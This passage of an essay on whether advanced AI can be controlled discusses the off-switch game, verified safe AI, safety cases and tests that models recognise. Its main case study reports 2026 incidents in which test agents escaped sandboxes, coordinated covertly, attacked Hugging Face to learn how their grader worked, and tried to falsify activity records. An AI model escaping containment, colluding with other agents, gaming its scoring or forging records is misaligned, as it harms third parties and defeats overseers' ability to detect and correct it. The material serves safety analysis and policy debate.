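If the machine waits, a well-informed person will allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad. The average value of waiting is therefore

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine does better by waiting, because the veto prevents the harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine with this goal never loses by waiting for a person who always decides correctly, and that it gains whenever it estimates that the action could turn out either good or bad. The veto must depend on what the action is worth, though. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the machine would do better to act at once.

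The advantage of waiting shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes. The table extends the example to other levels of confidence.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who is always right | Value of waiting for a person who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
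| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A machine that is certain whether its action is good gains nothing from even a perfect veto, and it loses by waiting if the person might stop a good action. In this example, the machine prefers to wait only if the person is more likely than the machine to be right about the action.

A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But a superintelligence might consider adults just as unfit to use one. It would also disable the switch just as readily if it was certain but wrong, when people would need it most.

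Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the person in the game make mistakes, they assumed that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, which may not be true of decisions that only a superintelligence understands. The person's choice is also the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. With another source, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

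*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the problem in which the person first communicates a preference to the machine. If the person doesn't always reason well, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Even then, uncertainty may not be enough, as the table shows for a machine that is 99% confident.

The game's biggest assumption is that the machine already aims to benefit the person. A machine with a different goal would treat the veto as an obstacle. The game shows that a machine can pursue a goal and also accept correction, but developers would still have to build one with the right goal and the right amount of doubt, and find out whether they had succeeded.

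### Proving that a system will stay within limits

Another approach is meant to work whatever the AI is trying to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI's output should take effect only after it passes a mathematical check. The check needs a world model, which describes how the output would affect the AI's surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A program called a verifier must then prove that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification or the chance of a violation is below some limit.

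Suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank. The specification is that the tank must never exceed 80°C. In the world model, each minute of heating raises the temperature by between 1 and 3 degrees. If the tank is at 50°C and the AI proposes to heat it for 10 minutes, the temperature can't go above 80°C, so the verifier approves the plan. If the AI proposes 12 minutes, the tank could reach 86°C, so the verifier rejects the plan, even though the tank might have reached only 74°C.

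The verifier doesn't need information about how or why the AI chose the plan. Even if the AI were trying to blow up the tank, it couldn't get a dangerous plan approved as long as the world model was right and the AI couldn't bypass the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss serious faults. OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory better.

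In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending the idea to much of the world's equipment. They argue that an AI "can't do what's provably impossible", however intelligent it is. They want software to carry a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware to run only software that has one. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus and tried to spread it with drones, the laboratory's DNA machine would not make the virus and the drones would not fly, because neither would have received a proof that this was safe.

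Dalrymple and colleagues say a program that checks such proofs needs only a few hundred lines of code. But writing and verifying even a small operating system took people enormous effort, so both groups expect AI to do most of this work. People have little need to trust the AI that finds a proof, because the checker will reject the proof if it is wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are probably too messy to verify, so they would use the models to discover useful methods and then turn those methods into ordinary code.

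### How much of the world a proof can cover

The proof about the tank doesn't apply to the real tank if the heater can actually raise the temperature by 5 degrees a minute. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that certain internal bugs would not make its software fail, but not that a circuit wouldn't break or that the landing would succeed. Dickson says that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

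Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson thinks a computer could predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people only by simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the scheme only replaces one problem with another, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality.

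*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. The tank's model gives only a range for each minute of heating, but that is enough to keep the tank below 80°C. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. If the tank warms by 4 degrees in a minute, a monitor can detect that the model is wrong and hand control to a simpler backup system. This works well when an error shows up before it does serious damage, but it would not help if the first sign of an error was an epidemic.

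A narrower specification can also make the problem much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens, and proving this wouldn't require simulating a human body. Such a machine would be valuable, but it might still make a virus that nobody had thought to exclude, and a superintelligence might be able to invent one.

For many purposes, even writing the specification is hard. "Never give harmful advice" lacks the precision of "keep the tank below 80°C". Designers can use something easier to measure than harm, such as the number of complaints, but an AI could then keep that number low by making it harder to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a powerful system tries to score well on it.

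People are probably the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring a plan to be safe for all of them. For a chatbot, a wide range would block nearly everything, because someone could misuse almost any useful advice. A narrow range would leave out some reactions, and a persuasive AI might bring those about. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model could be inside the AI, in a form people can't read or check.

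Small errors in a world model also add up. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the chance of failure at each step is 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failure is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI's work for a limited time and shutting the AI down safely if it doesn't pass another check. This helps most if people use each check to look for mistakes in the model, because a hundred short approvals based on the same faulty model are no safer than one long approval.

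Recent work still leaves a large gap between checking a model and checking what a system does in the world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that learn world models that other programs can verify. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in memory, planning or carrying out plans can also cause harm.

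Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, funds research on the approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency narrowed the programme's focus in May 2026 to tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. The agency plans demonstrations in areas such as secure software, electricity grids and clinical trial design, where people can write down much of what they need from a system. Success there wouldn't show that anyone could verify a general superintelligence, although secure computers would make it harder for one to escape.

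### Safety cases

A developer who can't prove that a system is safe may still be able to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), they became popular after a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics complained that fixed rules did not encourage developers to examine their systems' safety thoroughly.

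Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write software on its internal computers for 30 days. Its safety case has to support the claim that the agent will not copy itself or the company's data to computers elsewhere. Part of the argument might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach the internet | Outside testers spent two weeks looking for a way out and found none | The agent is no better at finding a way out than the testers |
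| No program the agent writes leaves the company without approval | The release system blocked all 500 unapproved programs in a test | Staff will recognise a harmful program before they approve it |
| Staff can stop the agent within a minute | They succeeded in all 20 surprise drills | Staff will notice that something is wrong |

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Twenty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in seven, by the same kind of calculation that engineers use for aircraft. More drills would improve that figure, but the assumptions are a bigger problem. If the agent is much more capable than the testers and staff, all the assumptions could fail at once. A reviewer might reasonably accept this case for a fairly weak agent and reject it for a superintelligence.

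Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that developers could use:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the system might be dangerous by itself, but the measures around it would prevent a catastrophe.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to believe judge the system to be safe.

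Developers can strengthen the argument that a model is under control by monitoring it, requiring human approval for its actions and limiting its permissions. But as systems become more capable, it stops being believable that they are unable to cause serious harm, and it becomes harder to be sure that the safeguards will hold. The safety case then depends increasingly on showing that the system is trustworthy. Relying on AI advisers to judge whether it is safe doesn't avoid this problem, because people would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy.

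Clymer and colleagues think developers will need safety cases to decide whether to train a system as well as whether to deploy it. OpenAI similarly wanted evidence before training in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company first wanted to use smaller-scale training and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This evidence is useful only if a larger training run doesn't produce a system that behaves differently in some important way. A good safety case would state that assumption and give reasons to believe it.

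A safety case can also give people false confidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports the criticism that adequate cases are very hard to write and to review. Boeing's assessment of MCAS was wrong about how pilots would respond. A safety case therefore restrains a company much more if an outsider can examine the evidence and refuse permission. In September 2026, Lehane said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on what AI systems can do. Whether such rules would help depends on whether regulators can judge the evidence and are willing to say no.

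### When a model recognises a test

Evidence of trustworthiness comes largely from a model's behaviour in tests, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes several examples. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to find information in a text, it commented, unprompted, that it might be taking a test. The later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of alignment in particular, and often identified their exact purpose.

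This ability seems to improve as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at distinguishing tests from other situations, with the improvement following a regular mathematical pattern. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would rate the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

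This result shows that the models contain information about whether they are in a test, but not that they use it to deceive anyone. The classifier might also be detecting differences in style that have little effect on the models' behaviour. Still, a model that had a reason to behave differently in tests would have some of the information it needed.

Running more tests helps only if the model sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it believes it is in real use, and recognises 95% of tests. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gives itself away at least once in 100 tests is

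1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

If it recognises 99.9% of tests, the chance is only about 9.5%. Testers can improve their chances by making tests look more like ordinary work, and a model that can't tell the difference may have to behave well all the time. But an ordinary programming task is much easier to imitate than a real opportunity to take over the world's computers.

### The case that nobody can rehearse

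Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book against building superintelligence, argue that even if a model can't recognise tests, people can safely run them only on systems that would fail if they tried to take over. They argue that the behaviour of the first system that could succeed matters most, and that people can't rehearse that or try again if the system takes control.

A shop owner has a similar problem with a new cashier. If the cashier never steals from a till containing £50 under a security camera, he may be honest, or he may have decided that £50 isn't worth the risk. The owner therefore can't infer much about what the cashier would do if he were alone with a million pounds. But a cashier who stole the million might be caught later, while nobody could stop a superintelligence that had already taken control.

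A patient system with harmful aims could pass a test without recognising it. If it realised that it was still too weak to win, it would cooperate until it was strong enough. Until then, people would see the same good behaviour as they would from a system that shared their aims. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that tests cannot easily rule out a system that behaves differently during evaluation.

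Engineers sometimes succeed at things they can't fully rehearse. Nobody could practise the whole Perseverance landing on Mars, but it worked because engineers understood the physics and could test many of the parts separately. An AI, however, could behave well during tests to make its developers overconfident. They would need a similarly good understanding of why it behaved well to have reason to expect it to keep doing so once it became superintelligent and powerful.

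Even if the objection is correct, a powerful system might not have harmful aims, and researchers might be able to detect them if it did. They might learn to read a system's aims from its internal workings, or design it so that certain actions are impossible. But developers can't reasonably treat a long record of good behaviour by weak systems as proof that a strong one is safe.

### Giving a system power gradually

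The usual reply is that developers can make each model only slightly more capable than the last and give it limited access at first, so people don't have to jump from a harmless system to an all-powerful one. A company might let a few employees use a new agent, then the whole staff, and only later connect it to customers' systems. If something goes wrong at any stage, the damage should be small enough for people to investigate.

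A model can pass its tests and still have serious faults, which limited use can reveal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model designed for long tasks, then suspended access when it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company reasonably sees this as support for deploying models in stages, but the method worked because people could still fix these failures.

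Gradual progress could also answer part of Yudkowsky and Soares's objection. A system with harmful aims would have to be clever enough to hide them until it could win. If less clever systems with similar aims came first, some of them would probably act too early and get caught, which would warn people while they could still respond. But this depends on capability increasing slowly enough for these weaker systems to appear, and on people treating the failed attempts as a warning about later models. If developers merely trained a model until the attempts stopped, the model might be better aligned, or it might only be more careful.

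Developers also have to ensure that the system has only the access they grant it. An agent with permission to use one computer poses a much greater risk if it can break into others. Limited deployment therefore needs reliable containment, at least until people have good evidence that the system is aligned.

Safeguards must also improve as fast as the models they are supposed to restrain. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and that this would let its safeguards improve with the models' abilities. This might work if defending is easier than attacking, and if the defending models are trustworthy and don't share a hidden fault with the models they defend against.

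Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). This is one expert's judgement, but it carries some weight because he was among those with most reason to think gradual progress would leave enough time.

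Finally, developers have to be willing to stop when they can't show that the next step is safe, even if a less careful competitor might go ahead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries jointly halt dangerous advances until development can continue safely, while people keep using today's safe applications. Someone who thinks control is achievable could support such an agreement, just as passengers wait on the ground while engineers finish checking an aircraft.

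## The 2026 breaches and the decisions to hold systems back

The plan to establish control first depends on developers testing their systems in safe conditions and stopping when the results are bad. In 2026, outsiders learned that two leading developers had failed to keep some of their tests safe. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest break-in was in April.

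### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, using sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and away from each other. It did not use all the safeguards that protect its commercial products. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack, an experimental one about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

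| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared system |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI notices some of this activity |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI's security team starts to investigate |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes repairing the system, and agents get back online and start exchanging messages again |
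| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, and the company begins stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and announces its involvement |

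OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They obtained some private data, passwords and keys, though OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

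OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents stopped attacking early on 12 July because their test runs ended, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI's alert came six days later. By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malicious intent.

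OpenAI had about six weeks of warning before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their tests and failed to act on others. The people who dealt with the July outage closed the security holes they knew about and let the tests resume. They did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that a working switch is of little use to people who don't know when to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time, but the people with the authority to do so lacked the information they needed to see that they should.

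### What the agents were trying to do

Each agent had to break into a program and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. The test's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the task. But they had read a published description of the test and believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the text. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. In fact, OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have passed days earlier without attacking anyone.

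OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions to their tasks. The difference matters for prevention, because a company that only hid the answers better would still leave the agents with a reason to investigate the scoring. OpenAI is also trying to remove the pressure to cheat by rewarding models that recognise an impossible task and ask for help or stop.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. One wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, but continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Franco and Gershenson had proved that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe in a group, and in this attack some agents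 abandoned their limits when others encouraged them.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found at least 20% of the agents they studied were interested in doing this, and about 7% had succeeded somewhere in their records. All the cases they found were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. But people rely on the same records to find out what agents have done, and the investigators could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

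Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, and fairly cautiously. The breaches show that agents can do serious damage in pursuit of something as trivial as a test score, though they don't suggest a plan to take power from people.

### How much the breach shows

OpenAI had not used the controls it already had. In a later experiment, the instructions and software it uses with its commercial models made agents over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding computer systems. The company also says that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Both claims come from OpenAI, which made them after it knew what to look for. Still, they suggest that much of the failure came from omitting known precautions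 rather than from lacking a method.

Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack another system given the chance, that is 1,000 agents. Making each one 100 times less likely to attack would still leave about ten, and one would be enough for a breach if it found a way out and told the others.

The breach cannot show whether people could control a superintelligence. The agents could find unknown security flaws, but they wasted days on a check that did not exist, got in each other's way and wrote their plans in language people could read. Hugging Face was able to cut them off. The failure was recoverable, and OpenAI has used it to improve its tests and training, as LeCun would expect. Yampolskiy could reply that the containment failed against systems far weaker than a superintelligence, and that a more capable system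 might not leave readable plans or give people a chance to cut it off.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Such a warning is more useful if later systems fail in similar ways than if they become better at concealing the same behaviour. The company found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning, which is therefore a bad sign for the next investigation, even though Astra stayed within its limits more often.

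### Pausing, restricting and shelving

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the experimental model and delayed several training runs. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must now pause the activity that triggered it. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

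After these measures, OpenAI still went ahead with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it classified the model as its first with "critical" abilities in cybersecurity. Two days later, it began giving access to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI therefore treated the danger as one it could manage by restricting what people could ask for. These restrictions help against malicious users, but they are not designed to stop a model that acts harmfully without being asked.

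Later in September, an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer holding back a model because it had failed a test of control.

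Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, after its own breaches. In November it announced that it would delay the start of pretraining, in which its next model would learn to predict large amounts of text, from November to January, or later if its safeguards were still not good enough. It said this longer delay was not a response to any incident. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in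 its internal systems. If a leading developer had that many problems, it had good reason to fix them before training a more capable model.

These decisions were voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The November delay shows that the company will sometimes stop anyway, but the policy makes stopping least likely when competition is closest, which is also when developers have the least time to check their work.

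*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Anthropic also had new shareholders to satisfy after going public in November, and its share price had briefly fallen below its initial offering price.

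### Who can ground a model

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The 2026 pauses were shorter, and the people who ordered them were in a very different position from those regulators.

| | Grounding the 737 MAX | The 2026 pauses in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the halt | National aviation regulators | The company that built the model |
| On what evidence | Two fatal crashes | The company's tests and incidents, and sometimes its judgement about future risks |
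| Who decides when to resume | The regulators, after approving a corrected design | The same company, once it is satisfied with its safeguards |
| Who can overrule the decision | Courts or governments, but not Boeing | The company's own leaders |
| What has to stop | Every airline's flights with that model | Only that company's work |

The companies acted on weaker evidence than two crashes, and Anthropic says no incident prompted it to delay its training. In this respect they were more cautious than the FAA, which let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, while customers and investors are pressing it to continue.

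A model can cause harm before anyone releases it, whereas an aircraft on the ground cannot crash. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from the public, but that alone would not have prevented an accident during internal use. The equivalent of grounding an aircraft would be for the company to stop running the model, or to run it only where it can do no damage.

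Investigating an AI incident also depends on the company's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to use AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read most of this material, and they could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its remedies would work, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

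The investigators also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced how they edited the report, though they stand by their conclusions. An air accident agency with legal powers has less reason to worry about this, because it doesn't need an invitation. METR has called for fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and check whether the planned remedies deal with the cause. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such investigations could take weeks or months.

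### Conditions for building superintelligence

Several proposals would require developers to wait, or at least get all of them to wait. The simplest is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton signed it.

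People who think control is achievable could support this ban, as they could the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. If Yampolskiy is right, the first condition will never be met and the ban will be permanent. The second condition depends on the public rather than on engineering. Even if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be controllable, the public could still refuse to have one, as people may refuse a new airport however safe the aircraft are.

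The Statement does not define consensus or buy-in, or specify who would decide that the conditions had been met. Governments would also need to know which training runs might produce a superintelligence, but nobody can be sure beforehand how capable a model will be. Scientists would have to agree about a system that nobody had been able to test safely at full power.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first, he expects great benefits in medicine and science, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they cannot. But people disagree about whether AI can be built safely, and this condition leaves the decision to a company that makes its money by building AI.

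In September, in the first part of the essay, he had proposed a slower pace instead. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the speed of development, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with outside evaluators.

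On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. An outside auditor would make it harder for a company to hide its own bad test results. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so an auditor who finds a model dangerous has no power under it to stop the model from being used.

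Some members of Congress want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed that American law should require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and slower development at the frontier. He also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. He does not think present models can do this without people, but he expects they may be able to soon. Earlier in November, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

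Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and people would use the time to study the new model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research, and says it may lengthen this period. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

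A simple calculation shows when such a rule would matter most. Suppose that each model takes T days to build its successor and has to wait w days before it starts. The number of new generations in a year is then

365 / (T + w).

| Time a model needs to build its successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
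| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

For a company that needs six months to produce each generation, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut the number of generations by a quarter to a third. For models that could produce a successor in five days, the same wait would cut it by more than 90%. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however quickly models could be built, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow up to 26.

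The rule limits only how often a new generation can appear. If each generation were far more capable than the last, four a year could still be too many for people to understand. Studying a model for 90 days would not help much either if people had no reliable way to find out whether it was trustworthy. A legal limit also has to be in place before self-improvement becomes fast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

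### How much smarter than people

OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

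According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. This is close to Yampolskiy's position on delegated control, in which people may be well looked after but no longer decide anything. Altman wrote on X that systems vastly beyond people's understanding "may also be beyond our control". Yampolskiy would say they will be, and would doubt that any safeguards could justify crossing the later thresholds. But OpenAI, one of the world's leading developers, now accepts that alignment alone would not be enough.

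To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive. An agreed measure would let rivals see whether they were all near the same threshold, provided they used the same text and divided it in the same way.

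Perplexity would not measure some of what made the July agents dangerous. Wijk and colleagues found that together the agents reached goals that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Connecting a thousand copies of a model or giving it internet access doesn't change its perplexity. Later training can also make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's other tests would have to cover these differences.

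For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which it admits has become harder as models have improved. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the plan builds on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree in advance how much their monitoring must improve before each new threshold. That would be much better than deciding case by case, because a company is more likely to set a demanding standard before it has a valuable new model waiting.

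Altman had already told the United Nations Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This amounts to requiring a safety case before training, but his statement did not give anyone outside OpenAI the power to reject the company's case.

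Alexandr Wang of Meta expressed similar doubts on 22 November. He found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of unrestrained self-improvement, or of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are in every field (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). But he calls it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and believes the industry can still build AI that gives people more control over their lives.

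Wang gave few details about how. In a later post, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of to speed up self-improvement. If companies reported how they used their computers, outsiders could check whether they were doing this, which they could not do with a general promise to be careful.

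### The case against restraint

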